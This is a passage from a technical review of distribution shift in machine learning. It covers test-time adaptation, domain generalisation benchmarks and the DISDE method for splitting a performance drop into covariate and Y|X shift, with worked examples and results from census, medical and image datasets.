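Test-time adaptation changes a trained model using only the unlabelled inputs it receives in use. The simplest version recomputes the statistics in the model's batch normalisation layers. These layers turn each feature $a$ into $\gamma(a-m)/s + \beta$, where $m$ and $s$ are normally the feature's mean and standard deviation in training. If a new camera halves the contrast of every image, these values no longer match the data, and replacing them with the mean and standard deviation of the current batch can largely undo the change.

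Normalizing features with the mean of a new batch relies on the batch having a similar mix of classes to the training data. Suppose a feature averages $+1$ for ill patients and $-1$ for healthy ones, and half of the training patients were ill. In a batch of only ill patients, subtracting the batch's mean moves their average to 0, and the feature no longer indicates that they are ill.

*Tent* (2020) also adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to minimise the average entropy of the predictions,

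$$-\sum_c \hat p(c\mid x)\log\hat p(c\mid x),$$

which is zero when the model is certain. This helps if the model's confident predictions are mostly right. But a model that puts every input in the same class with certainty also has zero entropy, and mistakes can build up as the model trains on its own predictions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes two remedies. EATA skips inputs with high entropy, and SAR looks for parameters where small changes hardly affect the entropy.

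Corrupted images are a favourable case, because blur or noise rarely changes the correct label. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) tests an image network on 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. The table shows average accuracy.

| Severity | No adaptation | Recomputed statistics | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9% | 90.4% | 90.9% |
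| 3 | 74.9% | 86.5% | 87.6% |
| 5 | 56.5% | 79.6% | 81.4% |

Most of the gain came from recomputing the statistics, and minimising entropy added only about one point on average. Each method reduced accuracy in 6 or 7 of the 75 conditions, mostly mild changes in brightness, fog or contrast that the original network already handled well. No method collapsed over a stream of 256 batches, but the test didn't include small or unbalanced batches, which are known to cause problems.

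Results on other shifts are much less consistent. In *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025), Tent changed the scores on five datasets by less than half a point. SHOT, which retrains the feature extractor on the model's own predictions, raised accuracy on tissue slides from 62% to 80% but lowered the score on a dataset of online comments from 55% to 14%. The score dropped even though the experimenters chose each method's settings using target labels, which a real user wouldn't have. A plausible reason for the drop is that SHOT's objective favours predicting all classes about equally often, while most of the comments belong to one class.

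### Do these methods beat plain training?

In domain generalisation, a learner has data from several source distributions but none from the target. In 2021, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that carefully tuned empirical risk minimisation (ERM) did better on average than methods designed for this setting. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites this result and a 2025 study, ERM++, in which a better-tuned version of ERM beat all recent methods on the same benchmark.

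Unlabelled target data didn't help much either. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, compared methods on eight datasets with realistic shifts. Three of them are shown here:

| Method | Tissue slides, new hospital (accuracy) | Land use, later years (worst-region accuracy) | Wealth, new countries (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 82.0% | 34.8% | 0.49 |
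| CORAL | 77.9% | 34.1% | 0.36 |
| DANN | 68.4% | 34.6% | 0.33 |
| Noisy Student | 86.7% | 37.8% | 0.42 |
| SwAV pretraining | 91.4% | 36.3% | 0.45 |

Alignment didn't beat plain training on any of the three datasets, though the tissue-slide results are noisy, with a standard deviation of 7 to 9 points between runs for plain training and DANN. The same DANN code did beat plain training on the standard photo-to-sketch test, so a faulty implementation probably doesn't explain the poor results. The two methods that helped on the first two datasets don't force the distributions to match. Noisy Student trains on labels that an earlier model predicted for the target images, and SwAV learns features from unlabelled images before training on the source labels.

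The most thorough recent comparison only partly confirms the older results. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on combinations of video, sound, text and other signals, without target data. They call the gains over plain training marginal. That fits sentiment analysis, where the best method gained 1 point, but the best method gained 4 to 6 points at recognising actions in kitchens and 8 at diagnosing faults in motors. It is hard to know which method to pick, because one that led on two of the four kitchen tests came last on motors, below plain training. An adversarial alignment method beat plain training in all ten comparisons of average accuracy across several source distributions, though by only 0.5 to 4.1 points.

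Large pretrained models can also help with adaptation. *COSMO* (2026) adapts a model with guidance from CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and text. It reaches 86.4% accuracy on Office-Home, a benchmark of everyday objects in different visual styles, which is 1.1 points above the best comparable method. This result doesn't show how well the approach works on shifts like those in WILDS.

*The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested adaptation on such models. With SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, six of seven methods lowered average accuracy across ten datasets that require fine distinctions, such as between types of aircraft. On four shifted versions of ImageNet, six of the seven raised accuracy, by up to 5 points. Adaptation was riskier for models that had already been fine-tuned. On a version of CLIP with a tuned text prompt, one method cut accuracy at recognising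 pet breeds from 87% to 61%.

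## Do real shifts satisfy the assumption?

Real shifts probably violate the assumption most often because the data lack a feature that affects the outcome. For example, among patients with the same recorded age, weight and blood pressure, a disease might affect 10% of those without some unrecorded factor and 50% of those with it. If 20% of these patients have the factor at the source hospital, the disease rate among them is $0.8 \times 10\% + 0.2 \times 50\% = 18\%$. If 70% have it at the target hospital, the rate there is 38%. The factor has the same effect at both hospitals and only its frequency differs, but a model without it as an input faces a Y|X shift of 20 percentage points.

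This shift equals the change in the factor's share times the factor's effect on the outcome, $(0.7 - 0.2) \times (50\% - 10\%)$. A missing feature is therefore harmless if it has no effect beyond that of the recorded features, or if it is equally common among similar patients at both hospitals.

Importance weights can't correct the shift, because these patients all have the same inputs and so the same weight. If both hospitals recorded the factor, the move would be a covariate shift, with weights of 0.375 for patients without it and 3.5 for patients with it. Weighting would then give the correct rate of 38%, although 1,000 source patients would have an effective sample size of only about 390. As with age in the earlier two-hospital example, whether the covariate shift assumption holds depends on the set of features as well as on the world. Adding features often makes the assumption more plausible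 but also makes overlap harder to achieve.

### Splitting a drop in performance

Outside designed experiments, $p(y\mid x)$ is rarely exactly constant, so a more useful question is how much of a model's lost accuracy comes from each kind of change. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) proposes a method for this called DISDE, short for "distribution shift decomposition". It needs enough labelled target data to evaluate a model, but not necessarily enough to train one.

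We can only compare $p(y\mid x)$ between source and target at inputs that occur in both. Cai and colleagues make the comparison on a shared distribution with density

$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)},$$

which is high only where both densities are high. Let $r_p(x)$ be the model's expected loss at input $x$ when the labels follow the source's $p(y\mid x)$, and $r_q(x)$ its expected loss when they follow the target's. Then

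$$\begin{aligned}
R_q(f) - R_p(f) ={}& \mathbb{E}_s[r_p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_p[r_p(x)] && \text{(inputs, source to shared)}\\
&+ \mathbb{E}_s[r_q(x) - r_p(x)] && \text{(Y|X)}\\
&+ \mathbb{E}_q[r_q(x)] - \mathbb{E}_s[r_q(x)] && \text{(inputs, shared to target)}.
\end{aligned}$$

In the earlier age example, the model's error rate is 5% on young patients and 20% on old ones, and the share of old patients rises from 20% to 80%. Suppose the relation between input and label also changes, so that the error rate on old patients is 30% at the target. The overall error rate then rises from 8% to 25%. The shared distribution is half young and half old, so the three terms are 4.5, 5 and 7.5 points. The first and third terms come from the change in inputs and account for 12 of the 17 points. The second comes from the change in $p(y\mid x)$ and accounts for the other 5.

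The terms call for different remedies. The 4.5 points come from a greater share of patients who were already hard to predict, and refitting with weights may recover some of those points. The hospital would need target labels or a new feature to recover the 5 points. A large final term, such as the 7.5 points here, is a reason to collect labels for the kinds of patients who are rare in the source.

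The analyst estimates the terms by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. With samples of equal size, each source example gets a weight proportional to the estimated probability that it came from the target, and each target example gets a weight proportional to the estimated probability that it came from the source. These weights are less prone to extreme values than density ratios because probabilities can't exceed 1. In the age example, an old source patient has a weight of 2.5 after normalisation, while the density ratio is 4.

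The split depends partly on the choice of shared distribution. With the source's mix of ages, the Y|X part would be 2 points, and with the target's it would be 8. Cai and colleagues found that other reasonable definitions of the shared distribution led to similar conclusions in practice. A more basic limitation is that DISDE tracks one model's loss. If a change in $p(y\mid x)$ raises the loss for some inputs and lowers it for others, these changes can cancel out, so a Y|X part of zero doesn't prove that the assumption holds.

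DISDE gives sensible answers when the cause of a performance drop is known. Namkoong's slides, *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, describe tests on US census data in which the model predicts whether someone has a job. When the source contained only people aged 25 or under and the target was the general population, DISDE attributed the drop to new inputs. In another test, a model trained in West Virginia had 70% accuracy there and 61% in Maryland. The model didn't use education, which affects employment, and Namkoong gives this as a case of Y|X shift from a missing feature.

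### Evidence from census and traffic data

*On the Need of a Modeling Language for Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct evidence on how common each kind of shift is. The August 2025 revision, retitled *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, covers 8 tabular datasets, 172 source-target pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 method configurations. Y|X shifts were the most common kind, and methods designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones.

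Older versions are often cited for a percentage, but the conference version, Liu, Wang and colleagues' *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, gives different figures in different places. In the introduction, the drop is due "primarily" to Y|X shift in 80% of 169 pairs. Later, Y|X shift explains more than half of the drop in 87.2% of the pairs, and more than 60% of it in 70.2%. The paper also describes the 169 pairs in two ways, as all possible pairs in seven settings and as the pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points. These descriptions conflict, because one pair from those settings had a drop of only 6.4 points. It is safer to say that Y|X shift explained most of the drop in most pairs.

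The conference version reports one pair from each of the seven settings in detail. The last column shows the share of variation in target accuracy explained by a linear fit on source accuracy, across 22 methods with many configurations each.

| Task | Source and target | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share from Y\|X shift | Explained by source accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California, Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 19% |
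| Moved home in the past year | Mississippi, Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 37% |
| Taxi trips | New York, Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 51% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska, Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 38% |
| Traffic accidents | California, Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 4% |
| Public health insurance | 2010, 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 75% |
| Income (simulated shift) | Mostly young, mostly old | 11.2 | 0% | 84% |

Source accuracy predicts target accuracy well in the two cases with little Y|X shift. In the other five, "accuracy on the line" mostly does not hold, so the best model on the source may be a poor choice for the target. The simulated shift, which Liu and colleagues made by resampling Californians by age, shows that a change in inputs alone can also seriously hurt performance.

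Income data from California and Puerto Rico show the hidden-feature problem. Liu and colleagues compared a model fitted to California with one fitted to Puerto Rico, and the predicted incomes differed most for college-educated people in business and education jobs. Those jobs depend on language, and the models had no language feature. According to Namkoong, adding language features to the California data made the model more accurate in Puerto Rico. It probably helped that California also has many people who speak little English, because otherwise the new features would not have overlapped between the two places. Liu and colleagues call this a heuristic case study rather than a rigorous analysis.

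These results are limited evidence about tabular data in general. The 169 pairs come from seven settings with one source each, so they are far from independent, and most of the tasks use US census data. DISDE also measures how much each kind of shift harms performance, not how often it occurs. If a flexible model has learned the true relation well, a large covariate shift can have little effect on its accuracy, and DISDE will then attribute little of the drop to that shift.

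Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, partly address the small number of sources. They applied DISDE to every ordered pair of 51 areas (the US states and one other) for three of the census tasks, 7,650 pairs in total, and again found mainly Y|X shifts. But they used the same census tasks, and members of the same research group ran the study.

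Older benchmarks gave researchers little reason to worry that $p(y\mid x)$ might change. In five popular tabular datasets, Liu and colleagues trained models on the largest demographic group, such as white men, and tested them on the smallest, such as non-white women. The models' error rates were close to the lowest achievable on the smallest group.

### Hospitals, schools and loans

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* covers more kinds of data and compares 19 methods, using 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks. The table gives the accuracy loss on some of these tasks for well-tuned gradient-boosted trees, a standard method for tabular data.

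| Task | What separates source from target | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil's next answer is correct | School | 34.5 |
| Repayment of a home equity loan | Estimated risk level | 22.6 |
| Death in intensive care | Type of insurance | 6.3 |
| Sepsis within six hours | Length of stay | 6.1 |
| Readmission of diabetic patients | How they were admitted | 5.9 |
| Diabetes | Race | 4.5 |
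| Income | Region | 1.3 |

The benchmark includes only tasks with a statistically significant gap, so it can't show how often shifts are harmful. It also doesn't show how many of these shifts are covariate shifts. Source accuracy and the change in label proportions together explained 99% of the variation in target accuracy. Label shift changes those proportions, but covariate shift usually does too, as it did at the two hospitals with different age mixes, so this result doesn't distinguish between them. The TableShift paper describes almost all real shifts as unknown mixtures of covariate, label and Y|X shift.

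When researchers create a shift by splitting a dataset on a variable that is also an input, no input occurs on both sides of the split. The covariate shift assumption then cannot be contradicted, but it is of no use for weighting, because weighting requires overlap and there is none.

TableShift found a correlation of 0.81 between source and target accuracy, while Liu and colleagues found weak relations, partly because the two studies compared different things. TableShift pools 15 tasks, and a task that is easy on the source is usually fairly easy on the target, which produces a correlation even if the ranking of methods within each task changes. Liu and colleagues compared methods within a single source-target pair, which is closer to the choice a user faces.

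Studies of medical models more often document a drop in performance than explain it. Hundreds of US hospitals use Epic's sepsis model, but an evaluation cited by Cai and colleagues found that it performed "substantially worse" than the company had claimed. The drop alone isn't enough to tell whether the patients were different or whether the relation between their records and sepsis was.

Changes over time can be of either kind. In the table of census and traffic results, the shift from 2010 to 2017 came mostly from the inputs, but Liu and colleagues found no other natural setting with a prominent input shift. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) instead attributes temporal shifts to hidden variables such as new policies, updated equipment and the seasons. It cites models of cardiovascular risk that deteriorated over the years, and models predicting death in intensive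 care that failed on patients with COVID-19, a disease that models built before 2020 had no input for.

Shift over time may be neglected because random splits hide it. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) reports that the TabReD benchmark's creators argue that all tabular data are inherently temporal, and that researchers should train on earlier rows and test on later ones.

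### Images and text

As argued earlier, the assumption is safer for images and text that people label from the input alone. Liu and colleagues accept this argument except when labelling noise is severe. The argument covers many of the benchmarks that shaped the field, but not every image task. When a model estimates a region's wealth from satellite photographs, for example, the labels come from household surveys, and two villages that look alike from above can differ in wealth.

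Image benchmarks also differ in the kind of shift they contain. *OoD Bench* (2022) identifies two kinds across the datasets that researchers use to test generalisation. In one, the target has features that the source lacks, such as a new drawing style. In the other, the correlation between a feature and the label changes.

The second kind can be a covariate shift in the pixels and a Y|X shift in the features a network extracts from them. In the earlier example of celebrity photographs, a photograph of a blond man has the same correct label in any collection. But if a network has reduced each photograph to signs of the person's sex, the probability of blond hair given those signs changes with the collection. An analyst can test for this with DISDE by replacing $x$ with the network's features and measuring how much of the drop comes from a change in the relation between features and label.

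For text, the missing feature is often the date. The answer to "Who is the prime minister?" can change after an election, even though the words of the question stay the same. A language model's inputs differ between the two cases if its prompt includes the date and recent news, but they may be identical if the model relies on its training data.

### Tabular foundation models and language models

Tabular foundation models are pretrained on many datasets, mostly synthetic, and take a user's whole labelled table as input, so they can predict new rows without further training. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues point out in *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) that the labelled rows and the new rows in the synthetic datasets normally come from the same process. The models are therefore trained to make predictions that assume no shift.

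*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine tabular foundation models on three TableShift tasks. Area under the curve fell by 0.003 to 0.060, and the type of pretraining data made no clear difference to how much it fell. The paper concludes that every model got worse, although its breakdown by pretraining type includes a few small improvements.

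These falls look small next to the 22.6 points of accuracy that tuned trees lost on home equity loans, one of the three tasks. Much of the difference may come from how performance was measured. Area under the curve depends only on how a model ranks borrowers, so it doesn't reflect the errors in predicted probabilities that arise when defaults become more or less common.

Training on simulated shifts has had mixed results. Helli and colleagues pretrained a model on synthetic datasets whose causal relations drift over time. On 18 datasets, 8 of them synthetic, its accuracy was 0.744, compared with 0.688 for the strongest alternative. Nguyen and colleagues found that the same model didn't close the performance gap on their 14 shifted datasets and did worse than the standard version on three of them. Those three consist of images, which are a hard test for a model designed for gradual change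 over time. *TAFFY* mixes up to four related environments in half of its synthetic pretraining tasks, some with covariate shift and some with label shift. It ranked first on 11 collections of benchmarks, but these measure general accuracy, so they don't show whether the model handles shifts better.

Few of these tests separate the two parts of a drop, but *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) does so using DISDE. For general language models, the closest test is by Zeng and colleagues, who put 32 labelled target examples in the prompt of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. It did significantly worse than a small neural network trained on 20,000 source rows that a language model had converted into lists of numbers. Current language models are much stronger and can take far more examples in a prompt, so this result is weak evidence of what they can do.

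Zeng and colleagues hoped that a language model's knowledge of the world would make up for missing features. On the 500 pairs with the most Y|X shift, replacing the raw columns with the language model's numbers raised the network's score by 2.4 points for income and 9.9 for moving home, but lowered it for public health insurance.

### Is the field's focus misplaced?

Namkoong argues that it is. In his view, researchers look for one universally robust model, which makes sense for recognising images, and choose sets of possible shifts for mathematical convenience without checking them against data. Under Y|X shift, such a model may not exist. In the example at the start of this section, the right prediction is 18% at one hospital and 38% at the other, so no single prediction for the same inputs can be right at both. Robust optimisation failed to beat ordinary methods on census data, which fits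 this criticism, since protecting against the wrong shifts would not be expected to help.

A defender can reply that covariate shift is still the right component to separate out first. DISDE depends on this step, because it uses importance weights to compare source and target at the same mix of inputs. In the age example, an analyst who saw only the rise in error from 8% to 25% couldn't tell that 12 of the 17 percentage points came from the change in inputs. Once the analyst has found and recorded the missing feature, the remaining shift is also covariate shift.

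Both positions are reasonable. The defence justifies using weights as one step in a diagnosis, but most of the methods assume that the whole shift is a covariate shift, which the defence doesn't justify. For tabular data whose labels are outcomes, such as income or illness, the evidence is against making that assumption by default. That evidence is strongest for moves between places and much weaker for changes over time.

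### Checking the assumption in practice

A user can start by looking for differences between source and target that the inputs don't capture, such as smoking habits, test equipment or the reason for a referral. Adding one of these as an input requires source data that contains it too, so it is best to record plausible candidates before anyone needs them.

A few dozen target labels can show whether a large Y|X shift has occurred, but they can't confirm that $p(y\mid x)$ is unchanged. In the hidden-factor example, if the source rate of 18% is known precisely, about 34 labelled target patients from the group would give an 80% chance of detecting the rise to 38%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Detecting a rise to only 23% with the same error rates would take about 490 patients.

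The same labels can improve the model. Zeng and colleagues used 32 labeled target examples to choose their network's settings, then fine-tuned it on another 32. For public health insurance, fine-tuning raised the score by an average of 1.2 points over all pairs of states, and by 5.4 points over the 500 pairs with the most Y|X shift. On two of the three tasks, splitting the 64 labels this way worked clearly better than using all of them to choose settings, and on the third it worked slightly better.

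With more labels, the user can look for where the relation between inputs and labels has changed. Liu and colleagues fit one model to the source and one to the target, both weighted towards the shared distribution, then fit a small decision tree to the difference between the two models' predictions. The tree describes the affected group by its inputs, as it did for the business and education jobs in Puerto Rico. This suggests which feature might be missing and where more labels would help most.
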